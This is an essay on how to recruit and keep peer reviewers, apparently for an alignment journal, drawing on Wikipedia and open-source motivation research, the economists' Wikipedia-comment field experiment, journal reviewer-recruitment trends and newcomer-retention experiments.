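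Calling peer review unpaid raises the same problem. A professor who reviews a paper at work gets nothing from the journal but still receives a salary, and Lakhani and Wolf would have counted a programmer in that position as paid. An independent alignment researcher living on a grant for a specific project may have to review in the evening. Employers and funders can therefore make it much easier for people to agree to review by treating it as part of the job, even if the journal pays nothing.

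### Why stated motives are weak evidence

A popular reason for contributing may have little to do with how much people contribute. Nov measured the correlation between each motive and weekly hours on Wikipedia, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no consistent relationship. The correlation for fun was 0.32. For ideology, the second most popular motive, it was only 0.11, which could easily be due to chance. Nov suggested that people might profess ideals without acting on them, though people with strong ideals may also have divided their time among several projects.

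Some unpopular motives predicted hours better. Editors rated what Nov called protective motives, such as feeling less lonely, only 1.97 on average, but these had a correlation of 0.31 with hours, almost as high as the correlation for fun. Perhaps loneliness leads few people to edit Wikipedia, but those few edit a lot. Even the correlation for fun is modest, since squaring it shows that differences in fun account for only about 10% of the variation in hours.

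Hars and Ou found a similar pattern. Building skills was the most common motive but correlated with effort at only 0.14, while the desire to sell related products, which 14% of people rated highly, correlated at 0.36. A reason that nearly everyone gives can't do much to distinguish busy contributors from idle ones. The sample was also small, at 79 people, so a correlation needs to be above about 0.22 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

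Lakhani and Wolf found that how creative people felt on the project best predicted how many hours they contributed, followed by being paid and liking the team. Needing the software was the most common reason for taking part, but it did not significantly predict hours. Together, the predictors explained 18% of the variation in hours. The rest came from things the survey didn't capture, such as people's free time.

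People's motives are better at predicting what they say they will do than how much effort they put in. Omidmand and Nosratabadi (2026), in *Motivation and Contribution in Open Source Software*, combined results from 29 samples with 9,632 people, mostly in open source but also in settings such as citizen science. Intrinsic motives had an average correlation of 0.49 with the intention to keep contributing but only 0.21 with effort. For extrinsic motives, the two correlations were much closer, at 0.32 and 0.28. Altruism had one of the largest gaps, with 0.53 for intention and 0.21 for effort.

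This difference between intrinsic and extrinsic motives is a little fragile, because it depends partly on one dissertation that reported an unusually high correlation of 0.89 between altruism and intention. Without that value, the difference could plausibly be due to chance. But it makes sense that volunteers would fail to act on good intentions more often than paid workers, because they have to find time for work that an employer would otherwise set time aside for. If an alignment journal surveyed researchers, more of them would probably say they were willing to review than would accept an actual invitation.

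*Individual Factors that Influence Effort and Contributions on Wikipedia* (2020) found that experience and effort predicted active contributions, but people's attitude to contributing, their confidence in their ability, and three measures of altruism did not. Because the model included effort separately, attitudes may still matter by making people try harder.

A more basic problem is that these surveys measure motives and work without changing either, so they can't establish which causes the other. People may edit more because they enjoy it, or enjoy it more because practice has made them good at it. Having more free time may also increase both. An organiser who wants more contributions needs to know how people respond to a change, and observing their behaviour is a better way to find out.

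### When China blocked Wikipedia

In October 2005 the Chinese government blocked Wikipedia in mainland China. Editors of Chinese Wikipedia in places such as Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore could still use it, but they had lost much of their audience and many of their fellow editors. Zhang and Zhu (2011), in *Group Size and Incentives to Contribute*, treated the block as a natural experiment, meaning an outside event that changes people's circumstances much as a researcher might. They compared what these editors contributed before and after it.

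When the group shrank, the remaining editors' contributions fell by 42.8% on average. Standard economic theory predicts the opposite, because people in a smaller group can rely less on others to provide a public good. Zhang and Zhu concluded that contributors get social benefits from their work, and that these grow with the size of the group, since writing an article is more rewarding when many people will read it.

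The unblocked editors had not chosen to lose their audience, so this is much stronger evidence than a correlation between motives and hours. Zhang and Zhu examined the same weeks in 2003 and 2004, in case people usually edit less in November. They also analysed new articles separately, in case arguments over controversial pages had affected the results.

It is less clear whether the loss of readers or of other editors mattered, because the block removed both at the same time. The remaining editors also had fewer people to argue with and fewer new articles to correct. The censorship may also have discouraged some of them. The 42.8% is therefore the effect of losing a large part of the community, not readers alone.

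An experiment in an online course suggests that having people to respond to is important. *Forum Size and Content Contribution per Person* varied the number of students in discussion forums and found that people in larger forums contributed more each. They asked for help about as often as people in smaller forums but wrote many more replies and other conversational posts. Most of the increase came from people who were especially responsive to others. Reviewing is also a kind of reply, so some people may do more of it when they can see who needs a review.

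More recently, Wikipedia has been losing readers while its editors can still work together. According to Pew Research Center, the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, reported in October 2025 that human page views had fallen by about 8% in a year, and attributed this to generative AI and AI search summaries. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* reported that the foundation worries fewer visits will mean fewer volunteers. The evidence for this is mixed so far. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025) found that both views and edits fell more for recent articles on subjects that ChatGPT handles well, but the effect on edits was weaker, and for older articles it was not statistically significant. This may be because editors care about each other at least as much as about readers, though an 8% fall is also much smaller than what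 happened in China.

### Is reviewing a paper similar?

Reviewing a research paper differs from editing an encyclopedia in almost every way that might affect motivation. Code review, in which programmers check a proposed change before adding it to a project, falls somewhere in between. The table gives typical cases.

| | Editing an article | Reviewing code | Reviewing a paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of task | Often minutes | Minutes to hours | Usually several hours |
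| Expertise needed | Often just a good source | The programming language and the project | A research speciality |
| Visibility | Public, with a history of every edit | Usually public | Usually private and anonymous |
| Speed of response | The edit appears at once | Often hours or days | Weeks or months |
| Personal use of the result | Low for most edits | High if the reviewer uses the software | Low unless the reviewer will build on the paper |

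Code review looks like the best comparison, but the surveys of open-source programmers mostly cover people who write code, and Gerosa and colleagues put developers and code reviewers in the same category. Writing a program is creative in a way that checking someone else's often isn't, so Lakhani and Wolf's findings about creativity may not apply to people who review code or papers.

Interest and learning probably carry over to reviewing, because they depend on the task and not on the website. A researcher can learn a lot by checking a proof close to their own work and very little from a routine paper outside it. This gives editors another reason, besides the accuracy of the review, to match reviewers to papers carefully.

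Personal use may motivate reviewers more in a small speciality than in a large one. At a big conference, reviewers rarely need the papers they receive. But if only 15 people work on a topic, several may want to use a new theorem in their own research, which gives them a strong reason to check whether it is true. An editor could ask the authors who is likely to build on the result, then check those people for conflicts of interest.

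Findings about audience and reputation apply only if the review has an audience. In Omidmand and Nosratabadi's analysis, wanting a good reputation correlated with effort (0.35) on platforms that publicly displayed status, such as points or ranks, but not on platforms that didn't. Only three samples lacked such a display, so the result is tentative. A confidential report has perhaps five readers, however large the field is. Publishing the review would give it more, and the Alignment Journal's reviewer abstracts do this for accepted papers.

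A published review in agent foundations might have only a few dozen serious readers, though these may include the people whose opinion the reviewer values most. Neither the Chinese block nor the forum experiment shows whether a small expert audience can replace a large general one. I expect an expert audience would motivate junior researchers most, because they have more to gain from being noticed.

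The biggest difference from peer review is that Wikipedia doesn't need any particular person to contribute. If one reader in 10,000 becomes an editor, ten million readers produce 1,000 editors. A journal editor in a small speciality may need most of the eligible experts to agree to review. Surveys of people who volunteered without being asked are not much help to the journal editor, who has to persuade busy people who wouldn't otherwise volunteer.

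Reviewing is also harder to split into small tasks. One Wikipedia editor can correct a date and another can add a source, but a reviewer often has to understand the whole paper before judging any part of it. A journal editor could still ask a statistician to check one analysis or a mathematician to check one lemma, which would take less time than a full review and open the work to people who know nothing about alignment.

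According to *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026), which covers 25 years of the English Wikipedia, overall engagement is declining and core contributors are taking on more of the maintenance, governance and discussion. If some of them leave, the rest will have to take on their work, much as experts in a research speciality do when one of them stops reviewing.

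## What makes an expert agree to review and then do it?

In one of the best experiments on how to persuade experts who haven't volunteered, Chen, Farzan and colleagues (*Motivating Experts to Contribute to Digital Public Goods*, 2020) emailed 3,974 academic economists between May and December 2016. They asked for comments on Wikipedia articles close to the economists' research. It was a field experiment, so the researchers assigned people to different treatments in their ordinary setting. Like most reviewing, the work was unpaid and needed an expert.

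### How the experiment worked

The economists came from RePEc, a public index of economics research. Chen, Farzan and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating Contributions to Public Information Goods*, started with the 31,670 people who had profiles there. They dropped anyone without a listed email address or speciality, which left 18,409, and then anyone with fewer than five papers, because their software used several papers to identify each person's expertise. The five-paper rule also made the sample unusually accomplished, with about 37% in RePEc's top 10%.

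The software identified the field in which each economist had recently published most. It then searched for Wikipedia articles using keywords from up to six of the economist's recent papers and picked the articles that came up most often. It skipped very short articles and any with fewer than 1,000 views in the past month.

Each email had the economist's field in its subject line. The researchers asked for 10 to 20 minutes of feedback and mentioned that an average Wikipedia article got 426 views a month. Two of them signed the message with their university titles. Recipients could click yes or no, and those who did neither got up to four reminders.

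The rest of the email varied in a 2-by-3 design, and the researchers randomly assigned 637 to 678 economists to each of the six groups. About half of the economists also learned that their articles would have over 1,000 views a month. Separately, about a third learned that the articles might cite their research, another third learned this and also that a Wikipedia page would publicly acknowledge their help, and the remaining third learned neither. All the recommended articles had at least 1,000 views, so the groups differed only in what they knew about the work.

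### From invitation to comment

| Stage | People | Share of previous stage | Share of everyone invited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited | 3,974 | | 100% |
| Opened the first email | 3,346 | 84% | 84% |
| Said yes | 1,603 | 48% | 40% |
| Opened the list of articles | 1,513 | 94% | 38% |
| Commented on at least one article | 512 | 34% | 13% |

The 512 contributors wrote 1,188 comments, an average of 2.3 each. Since 13% of those invited contributed, it took about 23 invitations to get three contributors. At the acceptance and completion rates of the *Journal of Public Economics*, it takes about five invitations to get three reviews.

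More than two thirds of the economists who said yes never commented, whereas only 6% of the economics journal's reviewers failed to deliver after agreeing. One likely reason is that the first group agreed before seeing the articles. Saying yes took one click and committed them only to receiving a list. A journal reviewer normally sees the title and abstract before agreeing, and knows that an editor and an author are waiting.

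An editor should therefore describe the task fully in the invitation, even if this puts some people off. If someone declines at once, the editor can ask another person the same day, but it may take a month to discover that someone who agreed won't deliver the review. *Trade-offs in motivating volunteer effort* (2019) reports a similar trade-off in an experiment with members of the public who volunteered for scientific research. Giving them more information reduced the number of contributions but raised their quality, as one would expect if it helped people avoid tasks that didn't suit them.

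Chen and colleagues posted 1,097 of the comments on the articles' discussion pages. By December 2019, three years after the experiment ended, Wikipedia editors had worked 114 of them into the articles, or about one for every 35 invitations. Trained students rated the quality of each comment from 1 to 7, and each extra point raised the chance that editors would use it by about 10 percentage points. But a bigger problem than quality was probably that nobody had to act on the comments. Journal authors have to answer their reviewers if they want to publish, so a journal should waste much less of its experts' work.

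### What changed people's answers

The table shows how people in each group responded, as a percentage of those who opened the email. The figures come from the *Electronic Companion* to the version of the study published in 2024.

| Personal message | Average readership only | Also told of over 1,000 views |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8% yes, 31.1% no | 44.9% yes, 28.8% no |
| Articles may cite you | 49.0% yes, 24.7% no | 51.3% yes, 22.7% no |
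| Articles may cite you, and public acknowledgement | 47.8% yes, 26.1% no | 49.6% yes, 22.5% no |

Mentioning a likely citation raised interest from about 45% to 51% among people who also heard about the high readership. The readership figure alone made almost no difference, and neither did adding public acknowledgement to the citation message.

The citation result is less certain than it looks. Chen and colleagues compared many pairs of groups, which made it more likely that one difference would look impressive by chance. After they corrected for this, the increase in yeses was no longer statistically significant. But all four groups that heard about citations said yes more often than either group that didn't, so mentioning citations probably helps a little.

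The test of readership was rather weak. The recommended articles averaged about 14,000 views a month, but the emails mentioned only "over 1,000". An economist deciding whether to spend 20 minutes on an article may not care much whether it has 426 readers or 1,000. A larger, equally true number might have worked better.

It is also unclear why the citation message would help. In the 2020 draft, the researchers treated a citation as a private benefit because it draws attention to the economist's work. In the published version, Chen, Farzan and colleagues (2024) treat the message mainly as a signal that the article matches the economist's expertise. The second explanation fits better with the finding that acknowledgement, another private benefit, added nothing, though few economists would care much about a mention on a Wikipedia project page anyway. But economists who received the citation message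 cited themselves more often in their comments, so self-interest may have played some part.

The 2024 version also reports that none of the messages had a significant effect on actual contributions, but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. If the citation message produces six more yeses per 100 opened emails, and a third of those people go on to comment, that adds two contributors per 100. With roughly 560 people in each group, a difference of up to four per 100 could easily be due to chance.

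An alignment journal that sends 100 invitations a year can't learn much by comparing two versions of its email. In the researchers' pilot, 41% of 51 people said yes without the high readership figure and 49% of 49 people said yes with it, but the difference vanished when they repeated the comparison with more than 600 people in each group.

### Should editors avoid famous people?

Better-known economists, as measured by views of their papers' abstracts on RePEc, declined more often. In the draft, Chen and colleagues attribute this to the higher value of these economists' time. But the companion's tables show that they were also more likely to reply. Compared with the least-viewed economists, the most-viewed were about 10 percentage points more likely to decline, 13 points less likely to leave the email unanswered, and about equally likely to agree.

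It seems worth asking well-known researchers, because a clear refusal does the editor very little harm and the better-known economists who contributed tended to write longer and better comments. But the sample had few real beginners, so we can't conclude much from it about doctoral students. *The effect of publishing peer review reports on referee behavior* found that when five journals published review reports in a trial, younger scholars became keener to review and senior professors less keen. Editors who ask only senior people may therefore miss some eager reviewers.

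### Does a better match produce a better review?

Chen and colleagues measured match quality by comparing the words in each Wikipedia article with the words in an economist's abstract, using a score called cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are lists of word counts for the two texts. Suppose an abstract contains "auction" twice and "bidder" once, while an article contains "auction" once and "bidder" twice. Multiplying the counts for each word and adding the products gives (2 × 1) + (1 × 2) = 4. Each list has length √(2² + 1²) = √5, so the similarity is 4 ÷ (√5 × √5) = 0.8. Texts with no words in common score 0, and texts that use the same words in the same proportions score 1.

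In the published version, Chen and colleagues found that economists contributed longer and better comments when an article more closely matched their work. They estimated that an increase of one standard deviation in similarity, a fairly typical difference between two articles, went with an 18% increase in comment length, compared with only 5% for a similar increase in an economist's reputation. The 18% includes articles that economists ignored, which counted as zero words, so part of the increase may come from economists choosing to comment on the articles closest to their work.

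This is a prediction, and it is weaker evidence than the comparison between the emails. The researchers assigned the emails at random, so the groups should have differed only in what they read, but they did not randomize match quality. An economist whose subject has a detailed Wikipedia article would tend to get a close match, and might also care more about explaining that subject to the public. Articles that share an abstract's technical vocabulary may also contain more errors that an expert would want to fix. Either could produce longer comments even if match quality had no effect. A better test would give half of the willing economists their closest match and the other half their fifth closest.

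SuggestBot, a program that recommends articles to Wikipedia editors based on their past edits, comes nearer to such a test. Chen and colleagues note that its personalised suggestions led to nearly four times as many edits as random ones. The effect is large, but random suggestions are a weak baseline. Most journal editors already choose reviewers with some care, although the organisers of the first ILIAD proceedings did assign papers at random. SuggestBot's users were also already active on Wikipedia, so the result concerns which tasks people choose, not whether a stranger agrees to help.

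The evidence that a good match between reviewer and paper matters is fairly strong, but nobody has measured how much an editor gains by replacing a reasonable match with an excellent one.

### Why did only 2% of psychologists agree?

Two of the same researchers, Farzan and Kraut, had much less success with an earlier request. They emailed 9,532 members of the American Psychological Society to invite them to review Wikipedia articles, and only 2%, or about 190 people, responded positively. The unpublished experiment varied what people learned about who had done the work and who would benefit from it.

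Chen and colleagues suggest that the economists responded better because the email mentioned their field in the subject line and first paragraph. This is plausible, but the two studies differed in too many other ways to confirm it. The psychologists were members of a large society, while the economists all had at least five papers and a public research profile. Economists may also feel differently about Wikipedia, or may have recognised Chen's name as that of a fellow economist.

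The percentages also measure slightly different things, because the economists' 45% covers only people who opened the email and saw neither a personal message nor the high readership figure. Across all the groups, 40% of everyone invited said yes, which is still 20 times the psychologists' rate, so the difference in definitions explains very little. Something about the people or the request mattered a great deal, and a personal, relevant email is one good possible explanation among several.

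### Why people decline

University of Michigan's *Motivating experts to contribute to open content* (2024) suggests four reasons why a good match might help. Experts need less effort to comment on a subject they know, enjoy it more, feel more competent, and care more that the public gets accurate information. The researchers' 2018 plan also contains a simple model of the decision. If each extra bit of work is harder than the last, at a steady rate, the model reduces to:

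contribution = match quality × (benefits − value of the time elsewhere)

The benefits include the good the work does for others, any personal advantage, and the satisfaction of helping someone the expert knows. Suppose the benefits are worth 7 per hour and the expert's time is worth 4. The model multiplies the difference by the match quality, so a match quality of 0.5 gives a contribution of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and a perfect match gives 3. But if a grant deadline raises the value of the expert's time to 7, the contribution is zero however good the match. These relationships are assumptions, but they help explain why well-matched experts so often decline.

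Reviewers who decline mostly blame a lack of time. In a survey of 551 reviewers for five biomedical journals, 258 had recently declined a request. Of these, 76% said that conflict with other work was a very or extremely important reason. Far fewer gave that weight to any other reason, including a tight deadline (about 30%), too many reviews for other journals (29%) and too little interest in the paper (21%). Only 3% gave it to a lack of formal recognition.

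Reviewers' highest-rated reasons for agreeing to review were the paper's contribution to the subject, its relevance to their own work, and the chance to learn something. They rated a sense of duty and the journal's reputation almost as highly.

These answers are less contradictory than they seem. "I'm too busy" is a polite way to decline, and busy people often find time for a paper they badly want to read. But some really can't, and an editor should believe them and ask again in a few months. The survey probably understates how many experts are too busy, since 38% of those it reached didn't give usable answers and may well have been busier than the rest.

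Participants in *Motivations and barriers to engaging in peer review* also described weighing several factors at once, and one alone rarely decided the matter. They disliked receiving immature papers or ones outside a journal's scope, which felt like a misuse of their time. Editors who reject such papers early therefore save reviewers' time and make them more willing to open the next invitation. Money and deadlines may also change some decisions, but they can have side effects that need separate treatment.

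### Is it getting harder to find reviewers?

*Recruitment of reviewers is becoming harder at some journals* (Fox, Albert and Vines, 2017) examined six journals in ecology and evolution. At four of them, the share of invitations that produced a review fell from 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015, mainly because people who replied to the invitation became less willing to review. Their agreement rate fell from 66% to 46%. The share did not decline at the other two journals, though their records covered fewer years.

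Newer figures are also mixed. *Peer review trends in six fisheries science journals* (Midway, Hendee and Daugherty, 2024) found that invitations per paper rose at four journals between 2011 and 2021 and stayed level at two. *The peer review process* (Holmstrup, 2024) reports that a Scandinavian dental journal sent two or three invitations per paper in 2006–2010 and six or seven in 2019–2024. The journal's editors now sometimes invite 20 people to find two reviewers.

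But Zupanc (2023), in *It is becoming increasingly difficult to find reviewers*, found no such trend at the *Journal of Comparative Physiology A*, a specialist animal physiology journal. Between 95% and 99% of the people who agreed to review for it did so. The *Journal of Higher Education* also did well between 2017 and 2022, with 1,860 completed reviews from 2,629 invitations (*Do Journals Have Preferences?*).

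| Journals | Period | Reviews per 100 invitations | Invitations per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four in ecology | 2003 | 56 | 1.8 |
| The same four | 2015 | 37 | 2.7 |
| Six in fisheries science | 2011–2021 | 44 | 2.2 |
| One in animal physiology | 2014–2021 | 61 | 1.6 |
| One in higher education | 2017–2022 | 71 | 1.4 |

The physiology figure slightly overstates how willing people are to review a new paper, because it includes revised papers. These usually went back to the people who had reviewed the first version, who would be more likely to agree than a new reviewer.

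The lowest acceptance rate comes from a medical journal that sent 551,000 invitations between 2012 and 2022. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Peer Review and the Diffusion of Ideas*, report that 18% of the people it invited accepted, 45% declined and 37% never answered. At that rate an editor needs more than five invitations for each acceptance, and more for each completed review if some who accept never deliver.

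Fox and colleagues found only limited support for reviewer fatigue, the explanation many editors give that people refuse because they get too many requests. People a journal invited six times in a year agreed 40% of the time, compared with 56% for people it invited once. But most people got only one invitation a year, and the average had not risen, because editors had found new people to ask. The agreement rate also fell about as steeply among people without repeat invitations. The study couldn't count requests from unrelated journals, however, so researchers may still have been getting more requests overall. Grant applications and administrative work may also have taken up more of their time.

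An alignment journal can't rely on finding new reviewers within the field, as the ecology journals did. If it keeps asking the same 15 specialists, fatigue could matter much more than it did in ecology.

### Does it help if the editor writes personally?

Experts may be more likely to agree to review when an editor invites them directly. At three of the four ecology journals with falling recruitment rates, assistants contacted reviewers on the editors' behalf. At the two journals without a decline, editors sent the invitations themselves. Editors at Zupanc's journal also write to reviewers directly and often add a personal note. They already know many of the reviewers, and many reviewers have published in the journal.

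None of this evidence is experimental. The fourth ecology journal had a decline without using assistants, and the two stable journals served researchers in evolution and genetics, who may have been more willing to review. Zupanc's journal is also small, and a small journal can have both personal invitations and loyal reviewers without one causing the other.

Reviewers in close communities seem more likely to reply. The Scholarly Kitchen (2015), a blog about academic publishing, describes a study of 4,563 requests that the *American Political Science Review* sent in 2013. Almost 83% got an answer, compared with 63% at the medical journal. The blog attributes this to courtesy between colleagues. Even a refusal, if prompt, saves an editor a week or two of waiting.

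Personal invitations take little time for a small journal, so they are worth sending even though the evidence for them is weak. An editor who spends ten minutes on each invitation and sends five per paper would need about 42 hours a year for 50 papers.

### Inviting people from neighbouring fields

An editor who has to send 23 invitations to get three reviewers can't do so in a speciality of 15 people. In economics, where RePEc alone lists more than 30,000 researchers, the editor could send hundreds. Editors can therefore tolerate low acceptance rates much more easily when they invite people from outside the field, as long as they have time to find suitable reviewers and explain why they are writing. The Alignment Journal lets outsiders volunteer for listed papers, which saves the editor some of this work.

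Matching reviewers to papers is harder across fields because people use different words for similar problems. Alignment researchers write about AI systems that exploit flaws in their reward, while economists have long studied employees who game a bonus scheme. A program that counts shared words might rate these two subjects as a poor match, even though an economist who designs contracts could understand the alignment problem quickly. Editors can instead look at which methods a paper uses and whose results it depends on. They can also ask the authors which outside expert would be hardest to convince.

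The invitation can then give a specific reason for asking. For example, an editor might tell an economist that a paper extends their theorem about incentives to AI systems that can hide their actions. This resembles the citation message in the Wikipedia experiment but is more informative, since those economists learned only that an article might cite them. However, people whose work a paper builds on may judge it too kindly or press for more citations, so the editor should include at least one reviewer without that connection.

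Outsiders may also decline because they feel unqualified to judge a paper about AI. An editor can explain that another reviewer will assess the paper's importance for alignment, and that an economist, for example, only needs to check the model and the proofs. The invitation should include the abstract, the length of the relevant part and the report's due date. A weekday is also a better time to send it, since Wang and colleagues found that weekend invitations got fewer responses.

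Some invitations may do a little good even when people decline. Wang and colleagues compared people who clicked to decline, and so had probably seen the paper's title and abstract, with people who never answered. Both groups had cited the paper's corresponding author equally often before the invitation, but afterwards the people who clicked cited that author about 12% to 14% more than the others. The effect is tiny, roughly one extra citation a year for every 480 people who declined. It might be larger for alignment research, which many economists and philosophers have never read, but no one has tested this.

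An expert who declines can still help by suggesting another reviewer. In the biomedical survey, 14% of those who had declined said that knowing a more suitable reviewer was a very or extremely important reason. An alignment editor may know only a handful of people in contract theory or moral philosophy, but someone in the field can often think of a better candidate in a minute or two.

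## What makes a first-time contributor come back?

Getting one review from a new person can take several invitations and often an explanation of the field. The editor gets much more out of that work if the same person reviews again the next year. A modest change in retention, the share of contributors who contribute again in a later period, can greatly change how many reviewers a field has.

### The arithmetic of retention

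Suppose R people join a pool of reviewers each year, and a share s of the pool stays from one year to the next. Next year's pool is then s times this year's, plus R. It stops changing once the people joining exactly replace those leaving:

pool = R ÷ (1 − s)

If 40 reviewers join each year and half the pool stays from one year to the next, the pool settles at 80. If 60% stay, it settles at 100. Reaching 100 without improving retention would require recruiting 50 people a year, which is difficult when few people have the right expertise. With 60% retention, the pool grows gradually, from 80 to 88 in the first year and to about 93 in the second.

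The formula treats everyone as equally likely to leave, but newcomers usually leave much faster than veterans. If a share a of new reviewers returns after the first year, and a share b of the others stays each year after that, the pool becomes:

pool = R × (1 + a ÷ (1 − b))

With 40 people joining, a first-timer return rate (a) of 50% and a veteran return rate (b) of 80%, the pool settles at 140. Raising a to 60% adds 20 people, while raising b to 90% adds 100. Keeping veterans is therefore worth more in this example, although reviewers become veterans only by returning a first time. Veterans may also leave for quite different reasons than first-timers do.

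### How Wikipedia lost its newcomers

In March 2007, the English Wikipedia had 56,400 registered editors who made at least five edits a month. The number then began to fall. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2012) investigates why.

To test whether the decline came from worse newcomers, the researchers sampled 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011, and five raters judged their first edits without seeing the dates. The share who were at least trying to help fell from 92.2% in early 2005 to 79.8% in early 2006, about a year before the decline began, and then stayed roughly level.

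Between early 2006 and early 2007, the share of well-meaning newcomers who had an edit undone in their first session rose from 6.1% to 18.2%. The share still editing at least two months later fell from 25.6% to 11.7%, and it did not recover in the years the study covered.

Wikipedians had meanwhile built software to fight vandalism. Some programs revert edits automatically, while others, such as Huggle, let a person approve or reject an edit with one click. Among well-meaning newcomers whose edits were reverted, the share reverted through these tools rose from zero in 2006 to 40% by 2010.

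By custom, a Wikipedia newcomer who disagrees with a revert can ask about it on the article's discussion page. Editors who had reverted with Huggle answered only 7% of the time, while those who had used Twinkle answered 53% of the time, almost as often as those who reverted by hand. Twinkle adds shortcuts like Huggle's to the ordinary website, so using a tool doesn't have to make people unresponsive, though Huggle may also attract people who prefer not to talk. Another 918 newcomers tried to discuss a revert with a fully automatic program, and the major programs of this kind could not reply.

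Wikipedia's rules also became harder to change. Wikipedians accepted 27 of 217 proposed policies in 2005 and 24 of 348 in 2006, and by 2011 they proposed only 16. Editors also became more likely to undo changes to existing rules, especially changes by newer editors. This probably matters more to people who have stayed for several months, since few beginners try to rewrite policy.

### Did rejection drive people away?

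The evidence that reverting newcomers' edits made them less likely to stay is fairly good, but none of it comes from an experiment. Among 1,708 newcomers whom raters judged to be well-meaning, those who had an edit reverted had about 40% lower odds of staying, after the researchers adjusted for factors such as the year and the number of edits. The estimated drop was larger when the revert was made with a tool, but that estimate was so imprecise that the true difference could be very small. Newcomers who make clumsy edits may also be less committed in ways the raters couldn't see.

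However, reverts in the first session can't directly explain most of the decline. About 12 more newcomers in every 100 had an edit reverted in early 2007 than a year before. At the old survival rate, about 26% of those 12 would have stayed, so losing all of them would have lowered the rate by only three percentage points, but it dropped by 14. Deleted articles and later reverts probably account for some of the rest, and articles had also become longer and harder for a beginner to improve. Halfaker and colleagues found that survival declined over time even after they accounted for rejection.

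Warncke-Wang, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Participation in Peer Production Communities with the Newcomer Homepage*, note that other researchers repeated the analysis on 740 smaller wikis and found similar patterns. This makes it less likely that the cause was specific to Wikipedia, but the cause is still hard to isolate because growing communities tend to reject more work, add rules and run out of easy tasks at the same time. Engagement on the English Wikipedia is still declining.

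### An award for beginners

The most encouraging experiment on keeping newcomers is Gallus (2017), *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*. Each month from September 2012 to July 2013, around 3,000 people made their first edit to an article on the German-language Wikipedia. Gallus removed vandals, advertisers and people who had barely edited, which left about 370 each month, and randomly chose 150 to receive the "Edelweiss with Star", an award that came with no money. Winners received a message and a small picture on their discussion page, and their pseudonyms appeared on an official list backed by respected Wikipedians.

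The table shows the share of each group who made at least one edit in each period. The group with the award had 1,617 people, and the group without it had 2,390.

| Period after the award | With award | Without award |
|---|---|---|
| First month | 42% | 35% |
| First two months | 49% | 43% |
| First quarter | 52% | 47% |
| Second quarter | 34% | 31% |
| Third quarter | 27% | 24% |
| Fourth quarter | 26% | 23% |
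| Fifth quarter | 21% | 20% |

Retention was 20% higher in the first month and 14% higher over the first two months. In absolute terms, one extra person stayed active for every 14 awards in the first month, and one for about every 33 in the fourth quarter. The fifth-quarter difference could easily be due to chance. Some winners also received a higher award within the first six months, which may have helped the effect last.

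Award winners were still five percentage points more likely to return in the first month when Gallus excluded edits to the award's page and to the newcomers' own pages, so they weren't just returning to say thank you. They were also more likely to take part in discussions (19%, compared with 13%).

If a few kind messages increased the share of new reviewers who return by 13%, as in the fourth quarter, the 50% in the earlier example would become 56.5% and the pool would grow from 140 to 153, a good result for so little effort. But Gallus's newcomers had all made at least two edits, the first and last at least five days apart, so the award went to people who had already shown some interest in staying. Gallus also warned against trusting a surprising result too much, and calculated that a reader who thought the idea had a 5% chance of being true should now put it at about 51%, and that a few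 successful replications would raise that considerably.

A small field would find it hard to copy Wikipedia's award lottery for newcomers. The award's page did not mention that winners were chosen at random, and the newcomers who missed out probably never knew the award existed. Reviewers in a small speciality talk to each other, and some would wonder why a colleague's review had won. An editor could honestly praise every good first review instead, but that praise may mean less than the Wikipedia award, whose winners learned that over 4,000 newcomers had been potential candidates.

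### Barnstars and thanks

Contributors can also recognize one another. On Wikipedia, any editor can post a badge called a barnstar on someone else's page. Restivo and van de Rijt (2012), in *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production*, selected 200 editors from the most productive 1%, none of whom had received a barnstar, and gave barnstars to a random half. Over the next 90 days, median productivity was 60% higher among the recipients than among the others. Five recipients stopped editing, compared with 14 in the other group.

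These were very committed people, so the result may not apply to newcomers. Gallus mentions that Restivo and van de Rijt themselves warned in 2014 that rewards might reduce retention among editors with weaker ties to the community. The German experiment suggests this needn't happen, at least when the award comes from people newcomers have reason to respect.

A private thank-you may be enough to bring a contributor back. Wikipedia has a button that lets one editor thank another for a particular edit, and only those two benefit. Nieman Lab describes an experiment in which Matias, Kamin and colleagues identified 15,558 newcomers and experienced editors on the Arabic, German, Persian and Polish Wikipedias, then encouraged volunteers to thank half of them. More of that half were still editing two weeks later, but they didn't spend more time on Wikipedia (Bayer, 2020, *Receiving thanks increases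 retention, but not the time contributed to Wikipedia*).

This is less disappointing for a journal than for an encyclopedia, because a journal editor mostly wants a good reviewer to accept the next paper, not to spend twice as long on it. But the people who send the thanks may not benefit much. In a related experiment, the researchers asked some experienced encyclopedia editors to thank four people and gave others routine work, and found no clear effect on how much the senders contributed afterwards or how they felt about it.

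### Friendly welcomes often fail

The Teahouse, a forum on the English Wikipedia where experienced editors answer beginners' questions promptly and politely, is the best-known attempt to make newcomers feel welcome. A program invited 11,674 people who had registered in the previous two days and made at least five edits. The researchers randomly assigned 3,092 others to a control group that received no invitation. Morgan and Halfaker (2018), in *Evaluating the Impact of the Wikipedia Teahouse on newcomer socialization and retention*, conclude that the invitations increased retention in both the short and long term.

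The effect may be real, but the evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. The researchers planned six comparisons for Meta-Wiki's *Teahouse long term new editor retention* (2015), using three periods and two levels of activity. In the preliminary results, two were statistically significant (p = 0.048 and p = 0.031), and in both, invited newcomers were over 10% more likely to have stayed. A standard correction for six comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.008. Three other comparisons pointed the same way but were not significant, which is mildly reassuring, though all of them involved the same people.

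In a larger experiment on the French Wikipedia, Matias, Kamin and colleagues sent welcome messages to some of 57,084 new accounts, with or without an offer of personal help. According to Bayer's *Welcome messages fail to improve newbie retention* (2021), neither version significantly affected whether people edited within a week or how long they spent contributing. The researchers suggested that the Teahouse result might be a false positive. Personalising the Teahouse invitation doesn't seem to matter much either. In a 2012 test described on the forum's *Automated invites* page, people who got a personalised invitation visited about as often as those who got a generic one.

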